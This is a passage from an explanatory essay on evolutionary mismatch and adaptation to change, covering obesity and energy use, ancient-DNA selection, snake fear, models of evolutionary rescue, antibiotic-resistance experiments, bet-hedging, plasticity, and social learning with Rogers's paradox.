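If modern life makes people fat, it could be because they eat more or because they move less. The answer determines which evolved trait is poorly suited to modern conditions. *Energy expenditure and obesity across the economic spectrum* (McGrosky, Luke and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,213 adults from 34 populations, including hunter-gatherers, herders, farmers and people in industrial countries. Researchers measured energy use by giving people water containing rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen and tracking how quickly these left the body over one to two weeks.

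People in richer countries used more energy per day, mainly because they were bigger. Adjusted for body size and composition, age and sex, total expenditure was about 6% lower at the top of the economic range than at the bottom. Most of this decline was in the energy the body uses at rest, and the energy used for physical activity did not fall significantly. Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania used about as much energy for their size as Americans and Norwegians did.

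Lower energy expenditure could explain at most about a tenth of the rise in body fat that comes with economic development. McGrosky and colleagues attribute most of the rest to food. They did not directly measure how many calories people ate, but people whose weight is stable must take in about as much energy as they use. In the 25 populations with information on diet, body fat was also higher where ultraprocessed food made up more of the diet. The data come from a single point in time, so they can't prove that this food caused the extra fat, but they make a mismatch in appetite more likely than one caused by inactivity.

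This seems to conflict with *Physical activity and cardiometabolic health across an extreme lifestyle gradient*, a study of the Orang Asli, Indigenous peoples of Malaysia. Those who took more steps had less body fat and healthier blood. But walking may not be the reason, since extra weight can make people less active, and people who walk more may also eat more traditional food. Exercise protects the heart in ways that don't depend on weight, so inactivity may still be a mismatch that contributes to heart disease, even if it explains little of the rise in obesity.

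### Selection in the last ten thousand years

Ancient DNA shows that humans have kept evolving since farming began, although popular accounts of mismatch often describe a Stone Age body in a modern world. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analyzed the genomes of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years and 6,438 modern people. They tested whether each genetic variant had become steadily more or less common over time, beyond what migration and the relatedness of populations would explain. They found 479 places in the genome where selection had very probably acted, compared with 21 in a similar study two years earlier.

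Some of these variants became more common and then declined. One version of the immune gene *TYK2* makes people with two copies highly vulnerable to tuberculosis. It rose from almost nothing to about 9% of the population between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, and has since dropped to about 3%. It was presumably useful against some earlier disease and became harmful as tuberculosis spread. If so, it became mismatched to its environment, and selection has been removing it.

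The main genetic risk factor for coeliac disease, in which gluten from wheat damages the gut, rose in frequency from near zero to about 20% over the last 4,000 years, long after the population began to eat wheat. Selection favored it despite this harm, probably because it helped against infection. The disease therefore does not seem to be a simple case of bodies that have not yet adapted to farming.

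Geneticists can add up thousands of small genetic effects into a score that predicts a trait in people today. Over ten thousand years, the average score for body fat fell by about one standard deviation, and the scores for waist size also fell. Akbari and colleagues note that these declines could fit Neel's thrifty hypothesis if storing fat helped hunter-gatherers but became harmful once people produced their own food. Skeletons of early farmers show signs of poor nutrition, which makes that reading harder to accept, though famines may have been too rare for extra fat to be an advantage.

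The evidence covers only the second half of Neel's story, because a decline in these scores doesn't show that selection had once pushed them up. The scores also come from modern industrial populations, and the same variants may have had different effects on people who lived five thousand years ago. If the decline is real, West Eurasians were somewhat less inclined to gain weight when sugar became cheap than their distant ancestors would have been.

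### Snakes, cars and guns

Sugar and fat were valuable in the past, whereas cars and guns are dangers our distant ancestors never met. Psychologists have long claimed that people learn to fear snakes more readily than cars or guns, even though road crashes now kill about ten times as many people worldwide as snakebites do.

Martin Seligman gave the idea its modern form in *Phobias and Preparedness* (1971). Phobias tend to concern animals, heights and the dark, and rarely electrical outlets or hammers, though these injure many people. Seligman argued that evolution has prepared humans to learn certain fears quickly and lose them slowly. His claim can be true even if babies aren't born afraid of snakes.

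The Swedish psychologist Arne Öhman and colleagues tested this idea from the 1970s onward. They showed volunteers pictures of snakes, spiders, flowers or mushrooms, paired some of the pictures with a mild electric shock, and measured the volunteers' reactions by how much their skin sweated. After the shocks stopped, reactions to snakes and spiders lasted longer than reactions to flowers and mushrooms. Because flowers are not a modern danger, Hugdahl and Kärker (1981) compared snakes and spiders with electrical outlets, and again found that fear of snakes and spiders was more persistent.

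Experiments with monkeys are harder to explain by culture. Michael Cook and Susan Mineka showed edited videos to laboratory-reared rhesus monkeys that had no earlier experience of snakes. In the videos, another monkey seemed terrified of a toy snake, a toy crocodile, a toy rabbit or some flowers. The viewers came to fear the snake and the crocodile but not the rabbit or the flowers.

Other experiments measured attention. Öhman, Flykt and Esteves (2001), in *Emotion Drives Attention*, asked people to find the picture in a grid that did not match the others. Participants found a snake among flowers faster than a flower among snakes, and adding more flowers did not slow them down. The researchers took this as evidence of an inherited system for detecting ancient threats.

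Later work has weakened both lines of evidence. Lipp and colleagues (2004) found that people also pick out harmless animals quickly among plants, so part of the effect may be unrelated to danger. Brosch and Sharma (2005) and Fox, Griggs and Mouchlianitis (2007) added modern threats to the search task and found that people spotted guns about as quickly as snakes. The conditioning results have also proved unreliable. Åhs and colleagues (2018) reviewed 32 experiments that tested whether learned reactions to snakes and spiders are unusually persistent. Only ten found that they are.

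The search experiments show that learning can make a new danger as noticeable as an old one. They don't rule out an inherited bias, since people might notice snakes because of evolution and guns because of films and news. The monkey studies remain the best evidence for such a bias towards snakes. Much less evidence supports the further claim that people are badly equipped to fear modern dangers.

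A simpler explanation for most people's calm around cars is that they meet cars every day, usually without harm, and repeated safe encounters reduce fear of almost anything. People can also be careful without being afraid, as most are when they look before crossing a road. Fear of snakes does city dwellers little harm and still protects farmers where venomous snakes are common. This fear is a much weaker example of harmful mismatch than the diet of the urban Turkana.

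### How much the past has to be known

Neel's hypothesis depended on a guess about how often our ancestors starved, which shows how serious uncertainty about ancestral conditions can be. It is also easy to invent a past that makes any present behavior look like a leftover adaptation.

Comparisons between living populations avoid part of this problem. Researchers can learn whether city life harms the Turkana without reconstructing Africa 100,000 years ago, as long as they have good reason, from history and archaeology, to think that herding is closer than city life to the conditions of the group's recent past. Records of living and recent hunter-gatherers also let researchers check Neel's assumption about famine.

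These comparisons also suggest that some details of the distant past don't matter much. Foraging is far older than herding or small-scale farming, yet Lea and colleagues found no sign that hunter-gatherers have healthier hearts than herders or small farmers. For heart disease, the damaging change seems to be the recent shift to industrial life, and exactly what Stone Age foragers ate matters less.

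Living populations are still imperfect substitutes for ancestral ones. Lea and colleagues stress that no group today lives exactly as its ancestors did, and that human ways of life have always changed. Much of what researchers know about health in nonindustrial societies also comes from a few well-studied peoples, such as the Hadza and the Tsimane of Bolivia. The method works better for diet than for fear, because researchers can count snakebites among living people but can't infer from those counts how strongly snakes shaped selection among early primates.

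## How fast the environment can change before adaptation fails

Turkana herders who move to a city can change their diet within weeks, but natural selection takes many generations to adapt a population to the new diet. This delay creates an adaptation lag, which is the difference between a population's average trait and the trait that would now be best. A population can survive with a lag. Cities, for example, keep growing despite diabetes and heart disease. But if the lag causes deaths to outnumber births, the population shrinks and will die out unless it adapts in time. Biologists call survival through such adaptation evolutionary rescue.

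Whether adaptation comes in time depends largely on the speed of the change. Steady change and sudden change need different calculations.

### Following a moving optimum

In the early 1990s, Michael Lynch and Russell Lande modeled a population whose best trait value keeps moving in one direction. *Modeling evolutionary rescue*, by Uecker, Osmond and colleagues, treats this as one of the field's fundamental models.

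Imagine fish in a lake that warms a little every year. The trait is the water temperature that suits a fish best, which varies from one fish to another. We can measure it in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread within a population. Let the optimum rise by *k* standard deviations per generation, and let *L* be the lag of the average fish behind it. The population's growth rate per generation is then

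*r* − *L*² / (2*V*).

Here *r* is the growth rate when the average fish suits the lake exactly, and *V* is the width of stabilizing selection. If *V* is large, a fish can be far from the optimum and still do fairly well.

Extra heat tolerance helps more as the population falls further behind. In this model, the strength of selection is *L* / *V*. Offspring inherit only some of what made their parents successful, and the additive genetic variance, *A*, measures the variation that parents reliably pass on. The average trait therefore moves by *A* × *L* / *V* each generation.

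At first the optimum moves faster than the fish do. The lag grows, selection strengthens, and eventually the population moves as fast as the optimum. At that point *A* × *L* / *V* = *k*, which gives a steady lag of

*L* = *k* × *V* / *A*.

The population now follows the optimum at a fixed distance. It can do so indefinitely only if its growth rate at that distance is not negative, which requires *L* to be no more than √(2*rV*). Combining the two conditions gives the highest speed the population can sustain:

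*k* = *A* × √(2*r* / *V*).

If *A* is 0.4, *V* is 21 and *r* is 0.2, the limit is 0.4 × √(0.4 / 21), or about 0.055 standard deviations per generation. The table shows what happens above and below this limit.

| Speed of the optimum (standard deviations per generation) | Steady lag (standard deviations) | Growth rate per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 1.3 | 0.159 |
| 0.050 | 2.6 | 0.036 |
| 0.055 | 2.9 | about 0 |
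| 0.060 | 3.2 | −0.036 |

Doubling the speed from 0.025 to 0.05 doubles the lag but quadruples the loss of growth, from 0.04 to 0.16. So a population can cope easily with one speed but be close to failure at twice that speed.

The failure also takes a long time to show. If the fish start out perfectly adapted and the optimum moves at 0.06, about 130 generations pass before their growth rate turns negative. Until then the lake can stay full of fish, so someone who only counted them would see little sign of trouble.

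At the highest sustainable speed, the optimum moves by one standard deviation in 18 generations. That is about 450 years for humans, at 25 years per generation, and would be nine hours for bacteria that divide every half hour. Bacteria would have different values of *A* and *V* from humans, but this would matter little compared with their generation time, which is more than 400,000 times shorter. The time between steps limits how fast anything that adapts in steps can adapt, including institutions that revise their rules every few years.

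This arithmetic also shows why selection has not adapted people to modern diets. After a single abrupt shift, a population with the values above would need about 36 generations, or 900 years, to close half of its lag. Cheap sugar has been around for fewer than ten generations. Selection against diabetes is also probably much weaker than the example assumes, because the disease mostly appears after people have had children. Past human evolution seems to have been slow too. West Eurasians' genetic scores for body fat declined by about 0.0025 standard deviations per generation, about one-twentieth of the limit in the example, although the scores capture only part of the trait.

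Halving *A* halves the maximum sustainable speed, while halving *r* lowers it by only about 30%. A smaller *V* raises it, because a harsher penalty for missing the optimum makes the population adapt faster and so keeps the lag short. But individuals always vary around the average, so even in a stable environment the harsher penalty reduces the fitness of those off the optimum. Greater genetic variance also speeds up adaptation, but it leaves more individuals off the optimum at any time.

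Lynch and Reinhard Bürger later developed a fuller model in which new mutations replenish the genetic variance. Bell (2017) reports in *Evolutionary Rescue* that they estimated the limit at about 0.1 standard deviations per generation, roughly twice the figure in the example. The limit can be much lower in very small populations, where chance events can kill the last members. Bell also doubts the assumption that a trait can keep improving forever. However slowly a lake warms, it may eventually reach a temperature that no variant of the fish can survive.

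A more serious problem is that selection does not always get stronger as the lag grows. Chevin and Bridle (2025) point out in *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence* that this depends on how fitness falls with distance from the optimum. If all the fish do about equally badly once the water is much too warm, slightly more tolerant fish gain little advantage. Selection then weakens as the lag grows, and the population falls further behind until it dies out. Biologists call the lag at which this begins an evolutionary tipping point. Near such a point, a small increase in the speed of change could drive a population with a stable lag to extinction.

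Some field evidence suggests that the climate is already changing too fast for some populations. Bell cites a survey by Franks and colleagues of 35 studies of land plants, all of which found some adaptive response to climate change. Twelve of the studies estimated whether adaptation was keeping up, and eight of these concluded that it was not. The populations in those eight studies may not die out, because a population can fall behind for a while and still settle at a lag it can survive.

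### Raising an antibiotic slowly or all at once

In 2013 Haley Lindsey, Benjamin Kerr and colleagues at the University of Washington tested how the speed of change affects survival. They grew 1,255 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* in tiny wells and regularly transferred some of each population to fresh liquid containing the antibiotic rifampicin. According to Macmillan's *Apply What You've Learned*, every population began without the drug and ended at the same maximum concentration. The "sudden" populations reached the maximum right after their first transfer, the "moderate" ones halfway through the experiment, and the "gradual" ones only at the end.

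According to Bell, very few of the 801 populations exposed to sudden environmental change survived, while most of the 184 exposed to gradual change did. The 270 populations exposed to change at a moderate rate had an intermediate survival rate.

One reason is that more bacteria stay alive when conditions worsen slowly, so there are more chances for a useful mutation. The researchers found a second reason in the survivors' genes. The rare survivors of sudden exposure had a single mutation in a gene for RNA polymerase, the enzyme that rifampicin attacks, while survivors of the gradual increase usually had two or more mutations. When the researchers engineered bacteria with each mutation separately, some of the mutations helped only at low concentrations. But bacteria that had one of these could then acquire another, and the combination worked at the maximum concentration.

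A hypothetical example shows how much the order of doses matters. Suppose each of two mutations occurs in one of every ten million cell divisions, and a well holds ten million bacteria. At a low dose, the first mutation helps on its own. A mutant is likely to appear within a generation or so, and if it isn't lost by chance, its descendants take over the well. The second mutation can then occur in any of ten million bacteria. At the maximum dose, the first mutation is useless on its own, so a bacterium would need both at once. That would happen about once in 100 trillion divisions, and the population would die long before then.

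The University of Washington quotes the researchers' conclusion that rapid change "closes off paths that are accessible under gradual change." The engineered bacteria strongly support this explanation, because their most resistant combination of mutations could evolve only if the mutations came in a particular order. The difference in survival is harder to interpret. Populations exposed to the sudden increase spent almost the whole experiment at the maximum dose, while those exposed gradually spent only the end of it there, so the length of exposure may account for some of the deaths.

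Plants can adapt in a similar way. Busi and Powles exposed ryegrass, a common weed, to doses of the herbicide glyphosate that stressed the plants without killing all of them, then crossed the survivors. After three or four rounds, a third of the offspring could survive the dose that farmers use. Crossing had brought together genes that each gave partial resistance. Resistance could therefore build up in corners of a field where the spray is thin.

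Doctors use the same principle when they prescribe several drugs together, so that a microbe needs several mutations at once to survive. Uecker and colleagues note that this has worked against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, but that it is unclear whether a combination is always better than a single drug.

### The race after a sudden change

When the environment changes abruptly rather than gradually, the population starts to shrink at once. Its survival depends on whether a variant that can live in the new conditions spreads before the rest die out. Richard Gomulkiewicz and Robert Holt worked out the mathematics in 1995 and introduced the term "evolutionary rescue."

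In theory, a population that adaptation saves from extinction follows a U-shaped curve in size. Suppose the original type shrinks by a proportion *d* each generation, while a rare mutant type grows by a proportion *g*. The total falls at first because nearly every individual is of the original type. It rises later, when most of the original type has died and the mutant's descendants are numerous. If no mutant becomes established, the population declines to extinction.

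Orr and Unckless (2014), in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, give a simple formula for the chance that a new mutation saves the population. If *N* is the population's size when the environment changes and *u* is the chance that a newborn carries the rescuing mutation, the chance of rescue is roughly

1 − exp(−2*Nu* × *g* / *d*).

(They write *r* for the rate of decline and *s* for the mutant's advantage over the original type, so *d* here is their *r* and *g* is their *s* − *r*.)

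A population that shrinks by a proportion *d* each generation produces about *N* / *d* individuals in total before it disappears, and so about *Nu* / *d* mutants. Most mutants die out by chance even though they suit the new conditions, because a lone individual may fail to reproduce for reasons unrelated to its genes. If *g* is small, the chance that a mutant's descendants survive this early period is only about 2*g*. Multiplying the number of mutants by this chance gives the expected number of successful mutants, which the formula converts into the chance of getting at least one.

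In a population of a million with a mutation rate of one in a million, the chance of evolutionary rescue depends on how fast the original type declines. If it declines by 5% per generation, about 20 million individuals are born in total, and about 20 of them are mutants that grow by 5% per generation. Each mutant has a 10% chance of founding a lasting lineage, so two succeed on average, and the chance that at least one does and rescues the population is 1 − exp(−2), or 86%. If the original type declines by 50% per generation and everything else stays the same, only about 2 million individuals are born, about two of them are mutants, and the chance of rescue falls to 1 − exp(−0.2), or 18%.

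The example probably understates the effect of a harsher change, since conditions that kill the original type faster will often slow the mutant's growth too. Chevin and Bridle report that new mutations make the difference between survival and extinction only within a fairly narrow range of stress. The population survives milder stress without them, and they can't save it from more severe stress. But stronger stress can also make rescue more likely, because when the original type dies quickly, it leaves food and space for the mutants. Uecker and colleagues therefore consider it unclear in general when stronger stress helps rescue and when it hinders it.

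The rescuing variant may also have been present before the change. If 20 copies already exist in the example, each again with a 10% chance of success, the chance of rescue from these copies alone is 86%. This is the same whether the original type declines by 5% or by 50%, because existing copies don't depend on how long the rest of the population lasts. Orr and Unckless show that existing copies are more likely than new mutations to save the population when the variant's initial frequency is above *u* / *d*. That threshold is one individual in 50,000 with a 5% decline and one in 500,000 with a 50% decline. Variation that was useless or slightly harmful in the past therefore matters most when the change is severe.

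The decline is also less deep if the variant is already present. Orr and Unckless simulated populations of 10,000 in which the original type shrank by 1% per generation and the variant grew by 1%. By their equations, the average rescued population falls to a low of about 1,400 after some 265 generations if the variant was already present, and to about 1,000 after some 300 generations if it has to arise by mutation.

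### Rescue in yeast and bacteria

Microbes are well suited to testing these predictions because researchers can keep hundreds of populations and watch many generations within days. Andrew Gonzalez and Graham Bell used a robot to expose many yeast populations to a concentration of salt that kills most yeast. Populations that started larger were more likely to recover because they were more likely to include one of the rare cells that could tolerate the salt.

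In that experiment, the tolerant cells were there from the beginning. Samani and Bell removed this advantage by starting each yeast population from genetically identical cells, so any adaptation had to come from new mutations. They grew the populations in vessels of different sizes and raised the salt concentration step by step. At a concentration that almost stopped the original yeast from growing, populations from larger vessels grew faster than those from smaller ones. The larger populations had produced more mutations, as well as mutations with larger effects.

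Ramsayer, Kaltz and Hochberg (2013), in *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient*, tested how population size affects survival. They gave the antibiotic streptomycin to bacteria in wells of 0.2 or 1.5 milliliters, so the large populations had about 7.5 times as many cells. After 86 hours, 3 of the 47 small populations had survived (6%), compared with 25 of the 48 large ones (52%).

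These results fit the formula reasonably well. A 6% chance of rescue implies an average of 0.066 successful mutants per population. With 7.5 times as many cells, the average should be 0.49, which gives a 39% chance of rescue. That is below the observed 52%, but the prediction is based on only three surviving small populations, so it could easily be off by that much.

The strength of the dose had no detectable effect on survival, although the highest was more than three times the lowest. A faster decline is expected to make rescue less likely, but it would have mattered little here if most of the rescuing mutants were present before the drug arrived, since their chance of success doesn't depend on how fast the other cells die. The populations had grown for a day beforehand, which gave mutants time to appear. The resistant cells could also grow at twice the experiment's highest dose, so even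 the strongest treatment probably did them little harm.

Ramsayer and colleagues tested the effect of genetic variety in a separate experiment. They let eight bacterial populations evolve for about 100 generations, then mixed them together. Some test populations came from the mixture and others from a single cell. Depending on the dose, 60–80% of the mixed populations survived streptomycin, compared with 40% of those from a single cell. These percentages are rough because there were only ten populations of each kind at each dose. Nearly all the survivors were resistant at the end, while nearly all the populations that died out were still sensitive when last found alive, which is good evidence that the survivors persisted by evolving resistance.

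All the large populations in the first experiment shrank for two days, but those that later recovered shrank less on the second day because resistant cells were already multiplying. A slower decline can therefore be an early sign of rescue, at least when nothing else in the environment has changed.

Populations may also do better if they have already experienced a milder version of the stress. Gonzalez and Bell (2013), in *Evolutionary rescue and adaptation to abrupt environmental change*, grew two species of yeast at various salt concentrations for eight growth cycles, then moved them to a lethal concentration. Earlier exposure to high but survivable concentrations made rescue more common in baker's yeast but not in a closely related wild species. Bell tentatively suggests this was because baker's yeast tolerated salt much better to begin with. If even closely related species can differ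 in this way, exposure to mild stress does not dependably protect a population from severe stress.

Contact between populations can also help. Bell and Gonzalez grew yeast on plates with a gradient of salt. Rescue at the salty end was about twice as common when 5% of the cells moved between wells in each growth cycle as when the wells were isolated. Cells that had adapted to moderately salty wells could colonize saltier ones, so the gradient allowed yeast to adapt in steps, as gradual change over time does.

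A higher mutation rate, the *u* in the formula, can also help a population survive. In one experiment, a dose of the antibiotic cefotaxime always killed a normal strain of *E. coli*, but two strains with faulty DNA repair, which mutate much more often, could survive it. Most mutations that affect an organism are harmful, though, so at very high rates the damage outweighs the benefit.

Bell uses population size to explain why resistance to antibiotics is almost universal while resistance to vaccines is rare. Doctors usually give antibiotics after a patient has fallen ill, when the patient already carries huge numbers of bacteria. A vaccinated person's immune system attacks an infection when there are still very few microbes, so *N* is small and a resistant mutant is unlikely to be among them.

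### Why rescue is harder to predict in the wild

UBC's *Wild plants can rapidly evolve to rescue themselves from climate change* (2026) describes some of the best recent field evidence. Daniel Anstett and colleagues analyzed the genes of wild plants before and during a four-year drought that began in 2012. The populations that recovered were the ones that had evolved fastest. They had more genetic markers associated with hot, dry places, and their descendants lost less water through their leaves.

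The result fits evolutionary rescue well, but it is a correlation. Nobody could repeat the drought without evolution for comparison, and places where the drought eased sooner may have recovered partly for that reason. Chevin and Bridle explain that this is a general problem. Estimating the chance of extinction takes many similar populations, showing that evolution changed the outcome takes many generations of observation, and field researchers can't hold the weather constant. In many cases, biologists can only infer afterwards that a population must have adapted because it survived conditions that should have wiped it out.

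The laboratory results may not carry over to larger organisms either. Microbes have enormous populations and short generations, and they usually reproduce without sex. In many experiments the stress just slows their growth, and the population shrinks only because the researchers dilute it at every transfer.

In some cases, generation time alone separates wild populations that adapt from those that fail. In Hawaii, a parasitic fly finds male crickets by their song and kills them. A mutation that gives males silent wings like those of females spread within 20 generations. An introduced fungus has destroyed chestnut trees throughout their range, and the trees have apparently not evolved resistance. Bell attributes forest trees' poor record against new diseases to their very long generations.

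In other cases a lag does less harm than the models predict. As the climate warmed, great tits in a Dutch population began laying their eggs at the wrong time and raised fewer young. Chevin and Bridle report that the population did not decline, because the surviving young had less competition and were more likely to breed the next year. The population withstood the loss only because great tits normally produce far more offspring than are needed to replace the adults. If some other change, such as a loss of food, had used up that surplus, the same lag could have caused a decline. Plasticity, the ability of one genotype to produce different traits in different conditions, can also reduce the harm from a lag.

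Real environments change at uneven speeds and keep changing. Rising temperatures, for example, bring heatwaves and droughts that last for days or weeks. Heinen, Thakur and colleagues (2025) argue in *Effects of Extreme Climatic Events on Evolutionary Processes* that such events are hard to adapt to because they are irregular and vary in form. An event can also remove variation that the population would need to adapt to the next one. In one experiment with 517 natural lineages of thale cress, a small weed, from two regions with different climates, only lineages from the warmer and drier region survived and reproduced in hot, dry conditions, so much of the variety was lost.

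Zhou and Wang are more optimistic, arguing that extreme events can benefit a species in the long run by selecting for individuals that can cope with them. Experiments offer some support to both sides. Adapting to milder salt stress helped baker's yeast survive a lethal dose. But flour beetles that had lost genetic variation in a sharp fall in numbers, without gaining any relevant adaptation, were more likely to die out when they later faced a difficult environment. If prior adaptation explains the difference, a series of similar and gradually worsening droughts could prepare a population for a severe one, while a drought followed by a flood and then a new disease would leave it with less variation each time.

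## Plasticity, learning and culture as answers to change

A population depends less on evolutionary rescue if individuals can already cope with more than one set of conditions. Selection can produce this flexibility by favouring parents that have varied offspring, bodies that adjust to their surroundings, or animals that learn from experience or from each other. All of these have drawbacks, so whether they are worthwhile depends on how fast and how predictably the environment changes.

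### Varied offspring and adjustable bodies

Many desert plants live for a single year, and a drought can kill every seedling. Some of their seeds sprout after good rain while others stay dormant in the soil. Biologists call this bet-hedging, because the plant gives up some average success in return for less variation between years. *Bet-hedging and variability in plant development* traces the idea to theoretical work in the 1960s, and *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* cites clear evidence of it in the field.

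Suppose half of all years are dry, at random. A seed that sprouts leaves ten seeds in a wet year and none in a dry one, while a dormant seed has an 80% chance of surviving the year. If every seed sprouts, each leaves five on average, but the first dry year wipes out the population. If half of them sprout, the number of seeds grows by a factor of 5.4 in a wet year and shrinks to 0.4 of its size in a dry one. The arithmetic average falls to 2.9, but the long-run growth factor is √(5.4 × 0.4), or about 1.47 per year.

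Bet-hedging needs no information about the future. It helps when conditions change too fast for genetic evolution to follow and nothing signals the change in advance. If a cue reliably preceded wet years, a plant would do better to sprout only after that cue, which would be a form of plasticity.

How strongly should an organism respond to an imperfect cue? Measure the cue and the later conditions in standard deviations, let ρ be the correlation between them, and let the organism shift its trait by *m* for each unit of the cue. Its average squared distance from the best trait is then

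1 − 2*m*ρ + *m*².

The distance is 1 for an organism that ignores the cue (*m* = 0) and 2(1 − ρ) for one that follows it fully (*m* = 1), so following it fully is worse than ignoring it when ρ is below 0.5. The best response is *m* = ρ, which reduces the distance to 1 − ρ². Selection should therefore weaken plasticity as cues become less reliable, and remove it once the remaining benefit is smaller than the fitness lost by being plastic.

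### When each response pays

In *Evolutionary tipping points in the capacity to adapt to environmental change* (2015), Botero, Weissing and colleagues simulated populations of 5,000 animals whose insulation, such as a thick coat, had to match a temperature that rose and fell in cycles. They varied the length of the cycle relative to a generation, and how well a cue predicted the temperature. For each combination they ran 100 simulations of 50,000 generations, and much the same response evolved in nearly every run. Each kind of response evolved in a separate range of combinations.

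| Response that evolved | Speed of change | Predictability | Likely example in nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible plasticity, with adjustment throughout life | Fast, within a lifetime | Moderate to high | Hibernation |
| Irreversible plasticity, fixed during development | Slower, so one adjustment lasts a lifetime | High | Water fleas that grow helmets where fish hunt them |
| Bet-hedging | Too fast for genetic evolution to follow | Low | Dormant seeds |
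| Adaptive tracking, or ordinary genetic evolution | Slow, over many generations | Low | Gradual shifts in birds' breeding dates |

At a constant temperature, the simulated animals evolved a fixed amount of insulation. The more plasticity reduced fitness, the narrower the range of conditions in which it was beneficial, so species that lose more fitness by adjusting need more reliable cues.

Botero and colleagues then let population size vary and changed the conditions. Populations usually coped with large changes inside one region but often collapsed after small changes that took them across a border. In one case, the correlation between cue and temperature fell from 0.3 to 0.2, a difference barely visible on a graph. Animals that relied on the cue began to decline at once, and most such populations died out before the necessary mutations appeared. Botero and colleagues call these borders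 evolutionary tipping points, but Chevin and Bridle use the same term for the lag at which selection starts to weaken.

The collapses happened partly because fast, unpredictable change is hard to survive under any strategy. But populations that crossed into easier conditions also faced a higher risk of extinction, because switching strategies required changes in many genes at once. Moving between reversible and irreversible plasticity took fewer changes and was much safer. The borders may be less sharp in nature, since in the model a single genetic switch turns plasticity on or off.

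An experiment with *Dunaliella salina*, a single-celled alga from salt lakes, found a more gradual loss of plasticity. The alga's cells change in size and chlorophyll content with the salinity of the water. In *Reduced phenotypic plasticity evolves in less predictable environments*, Leung, Rescan and colleagues (2020) kept 32 populations for about 500 generations in water whose salinity changed at random twice a week. The treatments had the same long-run average and variance in salinity, and differed only in how strongly each salinity depended on the one before.

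The researchers then moved samples of each population to low and high salinity and measured how much the cells differed between the two. After ten days, the difference was smaller in populations from less predictable conditions, and predictability accounted for 62% of the variation in plasticity. Populations grown from single cells gave the same result, so the result was not due to different genotypes surviving in different salinities. Leung, Grulois and colleagues (2023) followed up on nine of the populations in *Phenotypic plasticity evolves at multiple biological levels in response to environmental predictability* and found a similar pattern in gene activity.

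Four more populations lived at constant salinity and remained about as plastic as those from highly predictable fluctuations. Responding to unreliable cues therefore seems to harm this alga more than keeping plasticity it doesn't use. But the measurements were of cell shape and contents, which are weak evidence about survival. *Experimental evolution of environmental tolerance, acclimation, and physiological plasticity* measured how fast 25 populations of the same species grew at different salinities, and found only weak effects of predictability after more than 200 generations.

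### Learning from experience

An alga can adjust only in ways its genes specify. An animal that learns can find out from the results which of many responses works, so learning suits changes within a lifetime that vary too much for a built-in adjustment. But the conditions have to last long enough for the animal to use what it has learned.

Suppose an inherited response is right on a fraction *q* of occasions. A learner pays a cost *K* to discover the right response, measured in units of the gain from one correct response, and then uses it for the *T* occasions before conditions change again. Learning pays when

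(1 − *q*) × *T* > *K*.

If *K* is 5 and the inherited response is right half the time, conditions need to last more than 10 occasions for learning to be worthwhile. If it is right 90% of the time, they need to last more than 50. Learning is therefore least useful when the inherited response nearly always suits the environment, or when the environment changes again almost immediately.

Selection can improve learning quickly. In *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection*, researchers trained parasitic wasps to associate a color with a place to lay eggs, then bred only from those that later chose that color. Within ten generations, all four selected lines had become better at learning such associations, while four control lines showed no consistent change.

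### Copying others

Learning by trial and error can be slow or dangerous, as when a rat tests an unfamiliar food that may be poisonous. Copying an older rat avoids most of the risk, but the older rat's knowledge may be out of date. Rogers (1988) analyzed this trade-off in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* by imagining a species in which some individuals learn for themselves and the others copy a random member of the previous generation.

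The environment has two states, each with its own best behavior. The right behavior adds 1 to an individual's fitness and the wrong one subtracts 1. In each generation, a disturbance occurs with probability *u*, after which both states are equally likely. Individual learners always find the right behavior but lose a share *c* of the benefit by learning it, so they gain 1 − *c*.

A copier's behavior goes back through a chain of other copiers to someone who learned it directly. If *p* is the share of copiers in the population, the chance that this happened *t* generations ago is *p*ᵗ⁻¹(1 − *p*). The chance that no disturbance has occurred since is (1 − *u*)ᵗ, and after a disturbance the old behavior is worth nothing on average. If copying itself is free, adding up all the possible chains gives a copier an average gain of

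(1 − *p*)(1 − *u*) / [1 − *p*(1 − *u*)].

When copiers are rare, this is close to 1 − *u*, so copying can spread if *u* is smaller than *c*. Copying is thus an advantage when conditions usually stay the same from one generation to the next and learning alone carries a large penalty. If conditions almost never change, a fixed inherited behavior is better than either kind of learning.

Suppose *c* is 0.5 and *u* is 0.1. The first copiers gain 0.9 and individual learners gain 0.5, so copiers multiply. But as copying becomes more common, fewer individuals check the environment and more copied behavior is out of date. When 89% of the population copies, copiers and individual learners both gain 0.5 on average, the same as everyone gained before copying appeared. Researchers call this result Rogers's paradox.

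The average hides a large difference between stable and changed conditions. After a long stable period, nearly everyone in the mixed population behaves correctly, and the average gain is about 0.94. If the environment then switches to the other state, only the 11% who learn for themselves behave correctly, and the average falls to −0.83. Six generations pass before half the population behaves correctly again. A population of individual learners would have gained 0.5 throughout.

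Human culture has done better than this. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, note that over the last 60,000 years humans have spread across a wider range than any other land species, and argue that social learning made this possible. Boyd, in *Culture*, gives the example of John Franklin's Arctic expedition of 1845. All 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, in a region where Inuit had lived for centuries.

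Rogers pointed to assumptions that might explain the difference. In his model, individuals don't prefer to copy the successful, and nobody improves on what they copy. According to Boyd and Richerson (1996), most animals that learn socially acquire only behavior they could have discovered alone, whereas human knowledge accumulates over generations. Copying gives people skills that no one could work out in a lifetime. But this knowledge is specific to the conditions in which it accumulated. The skills of experienced British sailors, for example, were not enough to feed them in the Arctic.

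The model also leaves out individuals who copy first and learn for themselves only when the copied behavior fails. With the numbers above, the environment switches about once in 20 generations. If everyone notices a failure immediately and without losing fitness, they gain 1 in most generations and 0.5 after a switch, for an average of about 0.98. Most of this advantage disappears if failures are hard to notice. In *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025) added an AI system that learned from the whole population and that people could copy with little loss of fitness, but average fitness still did not rise.

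### Preparing for conditions never met

Selection responds only to the past, but new conditions often combine familiar elements. A lineage that has met those elements in varied combinations may adapt faster to a new combination. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) tested this in *Facilitated Variation* by evolving simulated logic circuits, which turn four on-or-off inputs into one output.

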